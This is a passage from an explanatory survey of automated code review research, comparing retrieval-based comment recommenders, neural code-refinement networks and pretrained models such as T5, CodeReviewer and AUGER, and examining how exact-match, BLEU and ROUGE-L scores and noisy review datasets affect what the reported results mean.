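The absolute numbers are tiny. Heumüller and Ortmeier give the T5 model's exact-match rate as 2%, so 32% more is less than one percentage point. On BLEU, which gives credit for partial matches, CommentFinder's first suggestion was only 3% better. Exact match suits a system that copies, because a copied comment is either the same as the reference or clearly different, while a generated one can miss by a single word.

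Still, a network with millions of parameters should have been able to do better than a word count, and the reason it didn't probably lies in the data. CommentFinder can only get an exact match when a reviewer has already written the same words about another method. A small part of code review apparently consists of such stock remarks, and both systems could reproduce some of them. For about 97% of the test methods, neither system's first suggestion matched the reviewer's words. Some of those suggestions were surely good comments in different words, but we can't tell how many from the scores.

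Shuvo, Mahbub and Rahman (2023), in *Recommending Code Reviews Leveraging Code Changes with Structured Information Retrieval*, extended the idea with RevCom. CommentFinder works only on methods, so it cannot comment on a line that imports a library or declares a variable outside a method. RevCom works on any diff in a source file. It runs three searches, for similar changed code, similar file paths and similar imported libraries, and adds up the results:

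similarity(*Q*, *T*) = Σ *w*(*q*) · BM25(*q*, *T*(*q*))

Here *Q* is the new change, *T* is a stored one, *q* stands for each of the three items in turn, and *w*(*q*) is its weight. BM25 is a standard search-engine formula that counts shared words, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for document length. Gestalt pattern matching then sorts the ten best results, as in CommentFinder.

Shuvo and colleagues tested RevCom on about 56,000 pairs from four Python and four Java projects. For one change that made a variable public in the search engine Elasticsearch, RevCom found an old comment from the same project that begins "Could you explain why this needs to be public now?" The reviewer had written the same words about the new change. RevCom's BLEU was up to 49% higher than CommentFinder's and up to 24% higher than that of CodeReviewer, a pretrained model that generates its comments.

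Heumüller and Ortmeier report that RevCom's first suggestion had a BLEU of 14.8 when RevCom could search the same project's past reviews, and 8.3 when it could search only those of other projects. So much of what retrieval finds reflects the habits of particular teams. This makes the shared store behind RSharer look less promising, although the two systems use different data and measures.

Shuvo and colleagues emphasise a higher average BLEU score of 26.6. According to the documentation they cite for Google's translation software, text with such a score conveys the original meaning with some grammatical errors. This scale doesn't suit retrieval, because people wrote the old comments and their grammar is mostly fine. A low score usually means that the retrieved comment either makes a different point or makes the same point in other words.

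### Faults that nobody has described before

Retrieval can go wrong even when it finds the right precedent. Hong and Baik (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation*, give an example with two nearly identical Java methods:

```java
public ReadOnlyArrayInterface getArray(int index)
public ReadOnlyDictionaryInterface getDictionary(int index)
```

The reviewer of `getArray` wanted it to return `ReadOnlyArray`, and added that the interface was internal for Java. CommentFinder retrieved a past comment on `getDictionary`, which included both points but named `ReadOnlyDictionary`. CodeT5, a small pretrained model, generated "It should return ReadOnlyArray here." This used the correct name, copied from the input code, but omitted the second point.

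Hong and Baik attribute the difference to word frequency. Networks that write comments tend to produce common words like "it" and "should", which occur tens of thousands of times in the training comments. Half of the roughly 26,000 distinct tokens in those comments occur ten times or fewer. Retrieval copies whole comments, so it easily reproduces these rare words but can't replace a name that doesn't fit.

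A developer would probably understand the comment about `ReadOnlyDictionary` anyway. The problem is worse when the fault itself is new. Suppose the shop's developer handles unrated products by returning `None`:

```diff
 def average_rating(scores):
     """Average of a product's ratings."""
+    if not scores:
+        return None
     total = sum(scores)
     return total / len(scores)
```

The page will now crash in `rating_label`, as in the earlier example. A useful comment would be "`rating_label` can't format `None`, so the page will crash for unrated products." Nobody has written this comment before, because the fault is new.

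The store does contain the earlier version of `average_rating`, with the comment "This divides by zero when a product has no ratings yet." Without the description in quotation marks, the bags of words for the old and new versions have a cosine similarity of 95%. CommentFinder would very likely return the old comment, which is now false. DeepCodeReviewer's training on accepted code was meant to prevent this type of mistake, and its threshold allows it to show no comment, but that would still leave the crash unreported.

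A more general old comment might help. If a reviewer had once written "What happens if this is None?" about similar code, and the system attached that comment to the new line, the developer might check. Retrieval can supply a useful question about new code if the wording is general enough to apply. Even with a larger store of comments, it cannot determine that a particular value will break a function, because the search does not trace what the code does.

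Old comments contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025) describes RevAgent, a system of several cooperating LLMs that write review comments. Its developers attributed 48% of its poor comments to missing knowledge about the project, such as its coding standards. For example, a model could learn from one old comment that a team uses "average" rather than "mean", which it could not work out from general programming skill.

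Hong and Baik therefore combined retrieval with generation. Their system finds similar code in past reviews and gives the old comments to a pretrained model, which then writes a new one. Compared with the same models without retrieval, this improved exact match by up to 1.67% and BLEU by up to 4.25%. The gain was larger for rare words in reviewers' comments, at up to 24%.

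## Could a network make the revision a reviewer would ask for?

Code refinement is harder than the first two tasks in one respect, because the network has to write working code. The first researchers to try it borrowed the method from machine translation. A translation network learns from pairs of sentences in two languages, and a review log similarly contains pairs of older and newer versions of the same code.

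### Translating old code into new code

Michele Tufano, Pantiuchina and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Meaningful Code Changes via Neural Machine Translation*, collected 78,981 merged pull requests from Android, Google and the open-source project Ovirt, all of which used the review tool Gerrit. They extracted 239,522 pairs of Java methods, each containing the same method before the pull request and after the merge.

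The first half of each pair is the code from before the author's change, although Heumüller and Ortmeier describe it as the submitted code. In the shop's pull request, the pair would start with the original `return total` and end with the version that divides and checks for an empty list. The network had to learn the author's own change along with anything the reviewer had asked for, and the data did not separate the two. So the results show how well a network can predict developers' changes in general, and are weaker evidence about review.

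The network has an encoder, which reads the old method, and a decoder, which writes the new one token by token. Both are recurrent networks of the same family as the LSTM. The probability of a new method *y* given an old method *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Π *P*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁, *x*)

so each token depends on the old code and on what the decoder has already written. Training raises the probability of the version that the project merged.

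To get several suggestions, the researchers used beam search, which keeps the *k* most probable partial outputs at each step. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to starting a method's body with `double` and 0.4 to starting it with `if`. The most probable ending has a probability of 0.5 after `double` and 0.9 after `if`. With *k* = 1, the search keeps only `double` and produces an output with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. With *k* = 2, it keeps both beginnings, finds the more probable output (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), and returns both versions.

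For methods of up to 50 tokens, the network's first guess exactly matched the developer's code 21% of the time, and at least one of its ten guesses matched 36% of the time. For methods of 50 to 100 tokens, the figures were 16% and 30%. The paper's range of 16% to 36% therefore combines results for different method lengths and different numbers of guesses. The first-guess figures better indicate how usable a tool would be, since somebody would have to read the other nine suggestions.

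Pooling the data more than doubled the number of correct first guesses on the shorter methods. Three networks that each learned from one project got 105 right in total, while a single network that learned from all three projects got 228 right on a test set of about the same size.

### Replacing names with placeholders

The decoder chooses each token from a fixed list, so the names that programmers invent are a problem here too. The code from the three projects contained 370,519 different tokens, more than twice as many as the entries in the Oxford English Dictionary. A list this long makes a translation network slow or inaccurate.

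Tufano and colleagues' solution was abstraction, which replaces names and values with numbered placeholders. Here is the shop's function in Java:

```java
double averageRating(List<Integer> scores) {
    double total = sum(scores);
    return total / scores.size();
}
```

And here it is after abstraction:

```java
double METHOD_1(List<Integer> VAR_1) {
    double VAR_2 = METHOD_2(VAR_1);
    return VAR_2 / VAR_1.size();
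}
```

The researchers kept the 300 most frequent names and values in each project unchanged, and this example assumes that `List`, `Integer` and `size` are among them. The first variable in every method becomes the same placeholder, so the network can learn one pattern from many methods. The vocabulary shrank from 370,519 tokens to 740. A program stores which name each placeholder stands for and puts the names back afterwards.

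The network could fix the division by zero by adding `if (VAR_1.size() == 0) return 0;`, which uses only Java keywords, frequent tokens and a placeholder from the input. But it could not rename `mean` to `average`, as the reviewer's nitpick asked. It could write a new placeholder, but the program would have no name to replace it with. Tufano and colleagues therefore removed every pair in which the new version contained an unfamiliar name or value. This filter, the 100-token limit and some smaller filters left 21,774 pairs, 9% of the original set.

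Abstraction also hides what the code is for. The shop's original bug was that a function called `averageRating` returned a total. After abstraction, `METHOD_1` returns `VAR_2`, and nothing looks wrong. A comment describing the function would not help, because abstraction removes comments.

Many useful changes meet these restrictions. In one Android method, the network added a check that a callback exists before the program uses it, exactly as the developer had done. In another, it changed `>=` to `>`, fixing a bug that had kept a program from reaching the last entry in a buffer.

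Some of the matches are less impressive than they look. The network correctly changed a method called `getUser` from public to private. The developer had done this because only one place outside the class called the method, and the code there already had the user. The network received only a single method, so its input didn't include this information. It had probably learned that developers often make this change, and being able to offer ten versions made a match more likely.

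### AutoTransform: building names from pieces

Thongtanunam, Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *AutoTransform*, removed the restriction on new names by using byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in the training data. Common words end up as one piece and rare ones as several. For example, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Generation-based Code Review Automation*, show `buyOrders` split into `buy`, `Ord` and `ers`.

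The list of pieces stays short, but the decoder can combine them into names absent from its training data. If the encoding splits `averageRating` into `average` and `Rating`, the decoder can use `average` to rename `mean`.

Heumüller and Ortmeier give these exact-match rates for the first guess, on code from the same three projects:

| Methods in the test | Number | 2019 network | AutoTransform |
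|---|---|---|---|
| Revised code has no new names or values | 2,508 | 8% | 14% |
| Revised code has new names or values | 12,242 | 0% | 9% |

The 0% is a result of the design, because abstraction makes these revisions impossible. The second column is more informative. New names or values appeared in 83% of the revised methods, so the 2019 test left out most of the revisions developers make. The share was 63% in another dataset, described in *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (2022). The older network's 8% falls to about 1.4% across all the methods in the table. In *AutoTransform*, a set of slides about the paper, Zhu (2022) gives AutoTransform's overall rate as 9.6%.

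AutoTransform also replaced the recurrent network with a transformer. This may account for some or all of its improvement on methods without new names, where the older network was at less of a disadvantage. The older network scored 8% on those methods, well below the 16% to 21% in its own paper. New names can't explain that drop, so the two groups must have prepared the data or trained the network differently.

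Exact match gives no credit for a partial improvement. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured edit progress:

*EP* = (*k*₁ − *k*₂) / *k*₁

Here *k*₁ is the number of edits needed to turn the submitted code into the accepted code, and *k*₂ is the number still needed after the network's revision. If the code needed four edits and now needs three, edit progress is 25%. Returning the code unchanged scores 0, and a revision that increases the number of edits needed scores below 0. Among the six models compared, AutoTransform had the highest edit progress when revising code without a reviewer's comment, but it was not in the top three for exact matches. Which model is better depends on whether a developer wants a finished revision or a draft.

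Byte-pair encoding has outlasted the systems in this section. Sennrich, who helped introduce it to machine translation, writes in *10 years of Byte-Pair Encoding Tokenization* that the vast majority of LLMs still use it.

### With and without the reviewer's comment

*Towards Automating Code Review Activities* (Rosalia Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) compares two networks that revise code, one given the reviewer's comment and one not. Each example is a triplet: a method as the author submitted it, a reviewer's comment on it, and the method after the author's next revision. Unlike the 2019 pairs, the triplets isolate the changes made in response to review.

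They kept only methods with a single comment, because with two or more they could not tell which one had led to the change. They also discarded thanks, questions and requests for tests, and still applied the earlier rules on length and new names. The length limit alone removed 148,539 of 231,439 triplets, and 17,194 remained in the final dataset. The filtering made the test easier than real review, because every remaining method had received a comment and changed afterwards, so a network did not have to detect whether the code needed revision.

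The researchers trained two transformers on these examples. One received only the abstracted code. The other also received the comment, through a second encoder. Placeholders replaced any names from the code in the comment, so "change the type of sum to double" became a request about `VAR_1`. The table shows how often at least one guess exactly matched the author's revision on about 1,720 test methods.

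| Guesses allowed | Code only | Code and comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 30.7% |

The comment made the network's first guess four times as likely to be right, but with ten guesses, the network was only twice as likely to produce the right revision. The comment probably helped mostly with choosing among changes the network could already generate, and the code-only network could include several of those in its ten guesses.

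A manual analysis supports this. With ten guesses, the network with comments succeeded on 300 methods where the code-only network failed, but only 32 of these involved a kind of change that the code-only network never got right. The totals also imply that the code-only network succeeded on 43 methods where the network with comments failed.

Many of the code-only network's correct changes were simple. Of the 290 changes in its correct revisions, 124 removed code, which never requires a new name. But it also found a few real faults. In one method, it added a missing "not" to a condition where the reviewer had asked "Negation missing?"

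Tufano and colleagues also read 100 incorrect outputs from each network and judged 5% and 6% of them to be acceptable alternatives. These percentages are probably too low for incorrect outputs overall, because the team sampled 25 from each quarter of the BLEU scale even though most outputs were in the top quarter. In that quarter, four of the code-only network's 25 were acceptable. Even so, most of the incorrect outputs seem to be real failures.

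### How much did the comment's words contribute?

The network with comments also received markers around the code that the reviewer had commented on, and the code-only network did not. The gap between 3% and 12% therefore reflects both the text of the comments and their location, which is a flaw in the comparison.

In *Review4Repair*, Huq, Hasan and colleagues (2020) measured how much a review comment helps a network that already knows which lines to change. They trained two networks on 55,060 examples from Gerrit, with those lines marked for both. One network looked for the most probable revision given the code and the marked lines, and the other was also given the review comment. Adding the comment improved the accuracy of the first guess by 20% and the accuracy with ten guesses by 35%.

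If these are relative improvements, as the wording suggests, they are far smaller than the fourfold increase in the 2021 study. Knowing where to make the change may therefore have accounted for a large part of that increase. The studies also differ in other ways. Huq and colleagues took the marked lines in their training data from the author's edit, which locates the change more precisely than the position of a comment does, and their networks had to write only the changed lines.

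Reviewers' comments still supply information missing from the code. One reviewer told an author that a certain exception would never occur on Android, and the network correctly removed the lines that handled it. Another pointed out that a condition was always true. The network that received the comment deleted the condition, while the one that did not produced valid code that left the problem in place.

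So these networks were better at applying a criticism than at finding one. The gap has persisted with a better design. Heumüller and Ortmeier report that SMILER, a 2024 network trained on the 2021 data, matched 5.9% of revisions without the reviewer's comment and 17.7% when given it. CodeReviewer, the pretrained model from 2022, also takes the reviewer's comment as input when it revises code.

But a network that isn't given the reviewer's comment can score low even when it finds the fault. If the shop's reviewer wanted 0.0 for an empty list, a revision that raised an error would count as a failure, even though it addressed the right problem. The score with the comment measures more directly whether a network can carry out an instruction, and on that measure the first guess still failed to match the author's revision in seven out of eight cases.

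## What did small pretrained models add?

The revision networks of 2019 and 2021 started from random parameters, so they had to learn both Java and reviewers' habits from the same set of at most 22,000 examples. In 2022, three groups published systems based on small pretrained models. Unlike the retrieval systems, these could write new comments.

### T5 on raw code

In *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation*, Rosalia Tufano, Masiero and colleagues used a small version of T5 with about 61 million parameters. They pretrained it on 977,379 answers from Stack Overflow and 507,947 Java methods with documentation. They used answers rather than questions because the code in questions is often broken, and kept only answers that contained code and that other users had approved. They hid 15% of the tokens in each text and trained the model to fill them in. For example, it might receive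 `return total / ___(scores)` and have to supply `len`.

The researchers then collected 167,799 triplets, each containing a submitted method, a reviewer's comment and the revised method. This was about ten times as many as in 2021, because they roughly quadrupled the length limit and could now keep revisions with new names. They could keep those revisions because T5, like AutoTransform, builds names from pieces.

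One network learned all three tasks. The researchers also trained a T5 from random parameters to measure the effect of pretraining. The table shows how often each version's first guess exactly matched the human's text or code on about 16,780 test methods.

| Task | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Write the reviewer's comment | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Revise the code, given the comment | 14.1% | 12.1% |
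| Revise the code without the comment | 4.5% | 5.1% |

Pretraining helped less than one might expect, and it slightly reduced performance on the third task. Tufano, Masiero and colleagues suggest this is because the task involves no English and fine-tuning alone had taught the network enough about Java.

A second experiment supports this. The researchers fine-tuned both versions on only the 13,500 or so training examples from 2021. When given code and a comment, T5 with pretraining matched 29.7% of revisions, compared with 15.5% without it, and pretraining also helped with the code-only task. So pretraining nearly doubled the score when review examples were scarce, but raised it by only a sixth when there were ten times as many. The 2021 network, retrained for this comparison, matched 9.5%. The gap between it and the T5 without pretraining must come from other changes, such as the use of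 raw code.

### Were the other 98% of T5's comments wrong?

T5 received a whole method with no indication of what to comment on. In one exact match, it generated a request to check that an object called `supplier` was not null, including the necessary line of code. In another, it generated a suggestion to rename the variable `ann` to `rules` or `rulesAnnotation`.

The researchers read the 100 non-matching comments to which T5 gave the highest probability. Of these, 36 asked for the same change as the reviewer in different words, and another 10 made a different but valuable point. Of the 100 revisions made with a comment, 62 were valid, compared with only 11 of the 100 made without one.

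These numbers are much too high for T5's output as a whole. In *Code Review Automation*, Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024) instead drew a random sample of the non-matching outputs and judged only 2.6% of the comments and 15.7% of the revisions to be correct. When the exact matches are included, T5 made the reviewer's point in about 5% of cases and carried out the reviewer's request in a little over a quarter.

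Confidence is still a useful filter. Among comments to which T5 gave a probability above 0.9, 22% were exact matches. A tool could show only comments above this threshold, but it would then show nothing for most methods. T5 had only 356 exact matches in total, so at most about 1,600 comments, or one for every ten methods, can have passed the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues reran T5 on the same data and got lower scores. For revisions with a comment, T5 scored 9.0% instead of 14.1%. They don't discuss the difference. In their comparison, CodeT5 reached 16.1% on this task without any pretraining specific to review. CodeT5 is more than three times as large as the small T5, so its better score may reflect size as well as better pretraining.

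CodeT5 did worse than T5 at writing comments, matching 1.2% of reviewers' comments to T5's 2.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to T5's training on Stack Overflow, where questions are common, since many review comments are also questions. T5's relative advantage was largest on questions, where it matched 0.84% to CodeT5's 0.24%. But T5 also matched nearly twice as many of the other comments, so a simpler explanation is that it was trained on more English text about code.

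### CodeReviewer's data

In a code review, people discuss the difference between two versions of the code, so a review doesn't look much like a finished Java method or a Stack Overflow answer. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) therefore continued CodeT5's pretraining on real reviews to produce CodeReviewer, a model with 223 million parameters.

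The data came from 1,161 popular GitHub projects in nine programming languages and contained about 6.8 million hunks, of which 2.5 million had comments. Li, Duan and colleagues trained on the projects with the most pull requests and tested on other projects. This makes the test harder than a random split, because the network can't improve its score by repeating a team's usual remarks.

CodeReviewer takes a diff hunk as input instead of a whole method. Special tokens for "added" and "deleted" replace the plus and minus signs, and a third token, for "kept", precedes every unchanged line. A network that receives only the new version of a method can't tell which lines the programmer has just written, although reviewers are supposed to discuss those lines.

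The CodeReviewer dataset has outlasted the model, and *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still lists the dataset among current benchmarks. But *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) points out that datasets pairing comments with single hunks or methods miss much of the complexity of real reviews.

### Four exercises on one hunk

CodeReviewer's pretraining had four tasks. This part of the shop's pull request, with the comment "This divides by zero when a product has no ratings yet," serves as an example.

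```diff
     total = sum(scores)
-    return total
+    return total / len(scores)
```

| Pretraining task | What the network receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Diff tag prediction | The three lines of code without their tags | "Kept", "deleted", "added" |
| Denoising code diff | All three tags, but only the first two lines of code | `return total / len(scores)` |
| Denoising review comment | "This divides by ___ when a product has no ___ yet." | "zero" and "ratings" |
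| Review comment generation | The complete hunk | The complete comment |

For diff tag prediction, the loss is

*L* = −Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct tag for line *i*. If it gave the three correct tags probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the loss would be about 0.97, and certainty about all three would reduce it to 0. The task is meant to teach the network the difference between old and new code. There is also a shortcut, since a diff normally lists deleted lines before the added lines that replace them. A network that knows this can label two similar neighbouring lines without understanding either.

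The denoising code diff task hides 15% of the lines. To restore the last line here, the network has to infer why someone would replace `return total`. The full hunk includes the description "Average of a product's ratings", which would help a lot. The third task hides about 20% of a comment and leaves out the code, so the network has to predict "ratings" from the rest of the sentence.

Only the fourth pretraining task connects code with comments, and it is the same comment generation task on which the researchers later tested CodeReviewer. Much of what the paper calls pretraining was therefore additional training on that task, using about 2.5 million comments, roughly 20 times as many as the 118,000 in the fine-tuning data.

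### Three models of the same size

Li, Duan and colleagues compared CodeReviewer with CodeT5 and a transformer that had no pretraining. All three have about 220 million parameters, so size can't explain their differences. They also included the smaller T5, and fine-tuned every model on the same data.

| Model | Quality estimation, F1 | Comments, BLEU | Comments, information (1–5) | Comments, relevance (1–5) | Refinement, exact match |
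|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (61 million parameters) | 63.3% | 4.39 | 2.54 | 1.62 | 15.1% |
| No pretraining | 56.9% | 4.76 | 3.08 | 2.50 | Training failed |
| CodeT5 | 64.2% | 4.83 | 3.03 | 2.40 | 24.4% |
| CodeReviewer | 71.5% | 5.32 | 3.60 | 3.20 | 30.3% |

The quality estimation scores come from balanced data, in which half of the hunks had comments. Flagging every hunk would give an F1 of 67%, which is higher than three of the four models' scores and about five points below CodeReviewer's. At the 10% comment rate in Hellendoorn and colleagues' data, CodeReviewer's precision would fall from 79% to 29% if its error rates stayed the same.

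For review comments, pretraining on code alone did not help, since CodeT5 scored about the same as the model without pretraining. Pretraining on reviews did help, though it barely raised BLEU scores. Six programmers rated comments on 100 Java and Python changes that the researchers had picked for their quality. They rated information, which is how much a comment helps the author revise the code, and relevance, which is how well it fits the change. CodeReviewer's lead over CodeT5 in relevance, 3.20 to 2.40, is probably large enough for a user to notice.

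In one example, a new Java method returned `null`, and the human reviewer wanted an empty list. CodeReviewer wrote "return empty list instead?", while CodeT5 wrote "I don't think this class belongs here." The six programmers also rated the human reviewers' comments, but those ratings are not in the results table, so it is hard to judge how far scores of 3.60 and 3.20 are from a good human reviewer's.

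T5 got the lowest ratings, and Li, Duan and colleagues suspect that it was too small for the task. Its pretraining on Java may also have contributed, since the fine-tuning data covered nine languages.

In one refinement example, the reviewer had written "flip the conditions, null check should be done before" about this line:

```java
if (progressDialog.isShowing() && progressDialog != null) {
```

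Java evaluates the left side first, so the program crashes if the dialog doesn't exist. T5 deleted the null check, which removes the only protection. CodeT5 changed "and" to "or" but kept the order. CodeReviewer swapped the two conditions, exactly as the author had done.

Tufano, Dabić and colleagues later examined CodeReviewer's output for the Java part of the test data. It matched 27% of the revisions exactly, and about one in six of the others was also correct, which suggests a true success rate of around 40%. None of its 1,611 comments exactly matched the reviewer's. The researchers read the 100 with the highest BLEU and found that 50, or 3% of all the comments, made the reviewer's point. For example, CodeReviewer wrote "Can we use Guava's IOUtils here?" where the reviewer had written "Use IOUtils instead". There were probably more among the comments they didn't read.

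The same study looked at which comments T5, CodeReviewer and the retrieval system CommentFinder got right. The reviewer's comment had a median length of 6 words when the systems succeeded and 14 when they failed. The systems handled requests to rename a variable or change its type, but usually missed requests to move code elsewhere or to change which parts of the program may call a method. Such requests often depend on code outside the input, as with `getUser`.

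### Did the four exercises matter, or the data?

To find out what each task contributed, Li, Duan and colleagues repeated the pretraining with some tasks left out. They report the effect only on quality estimation.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 78.6% | 65.6% | 71.5% |
| Without the two comment tasks | 77.1% | 66.4% | 71.3% |
| Without diff tag prediction | 79.6% | 62.6% | 70.1% |
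| Without denoising code diff | 79.9% | 60.9% | 69.1% |

The differences are small. Even the worst of these versions kept two-thirds of CodeReviewer's lead over CodeT5, so no single task accounts for most of the improvement. Part of the drop in F1 is a trade-off, because the versions without the code tasks flagged fewer hunks but were right slightly more often when they did.

All the versions trained on hunks from real pull requests, and this may matter more than the design of the tasks. The paper lacks a useful control, which is a model trained on the same hunks with T5's ordinary token-hiding task. Another of its experiments also suggests that the data matters. Models trained on only one of Java, C# or Ruby were on average 2.3 percentage points less accurate on that language than the model trained on all nine languages.

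The comment tasks made almost no difference to quality estimation, which isn't surprising, since it involves no comments. They may well have been important for comment generation and refinement, but the paper has no such test for those tasks.

### AUGER: told where to comment

In *AUGER*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) made writing comments easier for the model by telling it which line to discuss. They collected 79,344 review comments from 11 well-known Java projects and kept only those that had led to a revision. After they also removed very short or long texts and comments that went beyond a single function, 10,882 examples remained. Their model was a T5 of the larger "base" size, which other researchers had already trained on Java.

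A program compared the submitted code with the revised code and put a special tag in front of the lines the author later changed. In the shop's second hunk, the author replaced the word "mean", so the tag would go before `mean = average_rating(product.scores)`. The network then only has to infer what the reviewer disliked about that line.

The test examples had tags from the same source, so AUGER received information that exists only after a review. In actual use, a person would have to select the lines. Choosing them is a large part of a reviewer's job, and Hellendoorn and colleagues' results showed that it is hard to automate. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that users could select every line they are interested in. But AUGER was trained only on comments that led to revisions, with no examples of code that needed no comment, so it would presumably comment on any line they selected.

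The researchers measured the output with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If *l* is the length of this series, and the generated comment and the reference have *m* and *n* words, the usual formula is

ROUGE-L = 2*l* / (*m* + *n*)

For one line that wrote to a log, the reviewer asked, "Should this be debug level? Seems like this could be really spammy." AUGER generated "can we just do this log to debug level". The longest series of words that appears in both, in the same order, is "this debug level", so the score is 2 × 3 / (9 + 12), or 29%, although both comments suggest the same change.

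With ten guesses per example, AUGER had a ROUGE-L of 22.97% and exactly matched 4.32% of the reference comments. Li, Yang and colleagues report that this exact-match rate was 14 times that of the best earlier method. The earlier methods included Tufano, Masiero and colleagues' T5, which Li, Yang and colleagues apparently didn't retrain on the tagged examples. AUGER's text processing also made exact matches easier by removing punctuation and capital letters and turning "is" into "be", which is why AUGER produces sentences like "could you revert this change since it be unrelated to the change".

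The fairer comparison is with an ordinary T5 of the same size that the researchers fine-tuned on their own tagged data. It scored 22.01% on ROUGE-L and 3.95% on exact match, slightly below AUGER. Removing the tag from AUGER lowered its exact-match rate to 3.31%, and removing its extra pretraining lowered it to 3.95%. On the test set of 1,088 examples, that is about 11 and 4 fewer exactly matched comments, respectively.

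Li, Yang and colleagues also used Bosu and colleagues' criteria to grade the usefulness of 100 of AUGER's comments and of the human comments on the same code. They rated 29% of AUGER's comments useful, 22% somewhat useful and 49% not useful.

| Grade | AUGER | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 29% | 45% |
| Somewhat useful | 22% | 17% |
| Not useful | 49% | 38% |

Combining the first two grades gives 51% for AUGER and 62% for the humans, a smaller gap than for clearly useful comments alone. The sample also favoured AUGER, because the researchers took it from what they call the best of the output. AUGER had learned to write "nitpick" often, and under Bosu and colleagues' criteria, a comment that begins with that word counts as somewhat useful.

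When the researchers read the sample more closely, they found only seven comments that were nearly identical to the reviewer's or had the same meaning. Even this count was generous, because it included the request to revert an unrelated change, although the reviewer had asked whether a particular class needed changing too.

Tufano, Dabić and colleagues left AUGER out of their own study because they couldn't be sure which of its published comments belonged to which test examples. The output had 987 comments for 1,055 examples.

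### An early trial of Codex

All three systems needed fine-tuning on thousands of reviews. Li, Duan and colleagues also tried a general model, OpenAI's Codex, which they describe as the largest language model for source code at the time. They had no direct access to Codex and couldn't fine-tune it, so they prompted it through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on it. Each prompt contained several diffs with their review comments, followed by a new diff. Codex produced no meaningful reviews and just copied comments from the examples.

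This informal trial provides little evidence about the effect of size. Codex had learned to continue files of source code, which contain few reviews, and Copilot was a code-completion tool. CodeReviewer was much smaller but had trained on millions of review comments. The trial mainly shows how quickly things changed. By 2026, researchers were testing general models as reviewers without fine-tuning them for the task, as in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026).

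One example from the trial also shows that BLEU can be a poor measure of a comment's quality. A developer had changed a log message about Docker, a tool for running programs in isolation, so that users would no longer see it by default. The reviewer wanted to keep it visible. CodeReviewer's comment made the same point, that the message "shouldn't be lower than the default visible INFO", and got a BLEU of 7.97. Codex's comment, "I think this is a good example of how to use the docker", scored higher, at 8.83.

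## How far can the reported scores be trusted?

The scores in the last four sections mostly measure how closely a program's output matches what reviewers and authors did. Heumüller and Ortmeier screened 691 publications and found 24 systems for the three tasks, published between 2015 and April 2024. The 24 papers used 48 combinations of task and metric, 22 of which appeared in only one paper, and other researchers had reused only three datasets. Most of the systems therefore can't be ranked against each other. CodeReviewer's dataset is the most useful for working out what a score means, because several groups have since checked parts of it by hand.

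### How the dataset turns reviews into right answers

For change quality estimation, Li, Duan and colleagues treated every hunk with a comment as suspicious and every hunk without one as correct. As with DACE, a missing comment counts as approval, even if the reviewer was tired or had already made the same point elsewhere in the pull request.

The comment-generation dataset contains only the earliest comment on each hunk. Suppose one reviewer of the shop's first hunk had asked for a clearer name than `total`, and a colleague had later pointed out the division by zero. The dataset would include only the request about the name, and a model that pointed out the division by zero would get a low score.

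For code refinement, researchers assumed that if the code's author later changed the commented lines, the change answered the comment. Tufano, Dabić and colleagues inspected 514 of the Java examples and found 49 in which the author had changed the code without doing what the reviewer asked. A model that followed the reviewer's instruction would be marked wrong on these.

### How many of the comments are unusable?

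Tufano, Dabić and colleagues discarded about 25% of the 2,291 examples they inspected from the test sets of T5, CommentFinder and CodeReviewer. In 281 cases, even a person couldn't tell what the reviewer wanted. Another 182 comments asked for no change, such as "Awesome work so far, Eli!" They discarded 32% of the inspected examples from CodeReviewer's comment generation data.

The training data has the same problem. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, labelled 270 of CodeReviewer's training comments by hand and classed 98 (36%) as noisy, meaning they were unclear or didn't ask for a specific change. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, found 184 unsuitable comments in a sample of 383 (48%). Of these, 98 asked for no change, 25 were too vague, and 61 depended on information outside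 the hunk.

The last group, of 61 comments, accounts for most of the difference between the two studies. These comments may well be correct, but nobody could have inferred them from the hunk alone. Without them, the share falls to 32%.

These percentages depend on judgement. Liu and colleagues' two annotators labelled the first 50 comments separately, and their agreement was only moderate until they discussed the cases. One of their examples of noise is "Why do we have this flag?", which could be a polite way of saying the flag is unnecessary.

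Noise in the test data isn't the main reason that scores for comment generation are so low. T5 exactly matched about 2% of reviewers' comments. Even if a third of the comments were impossible to predict, removing them would raise the rate to only 3%. Noise in the training data could do more harm, since a model trained on vague questions will tend to write them.

### Training on cleaned data

Liu and colleagues tested this by having an LLM decide which training comments to keep. On their hand-labelled sample, GPT-3.5 was very strict. It removed 87 of the 98 noisy comments but also 109 valid ones, and 63 of the 74 comments it kept were valid. The small 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was more lenient. The researchers then fine-tuned CodeReviewer on each cleaned dataset and on random subsets of the same size.

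| Training data | Number of comments | BLEU, all test comments | BLEU, valid test comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 |
| Cleaned by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 |
| Random subset | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 |
| Cleaned by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 5.97 | 6.63 |
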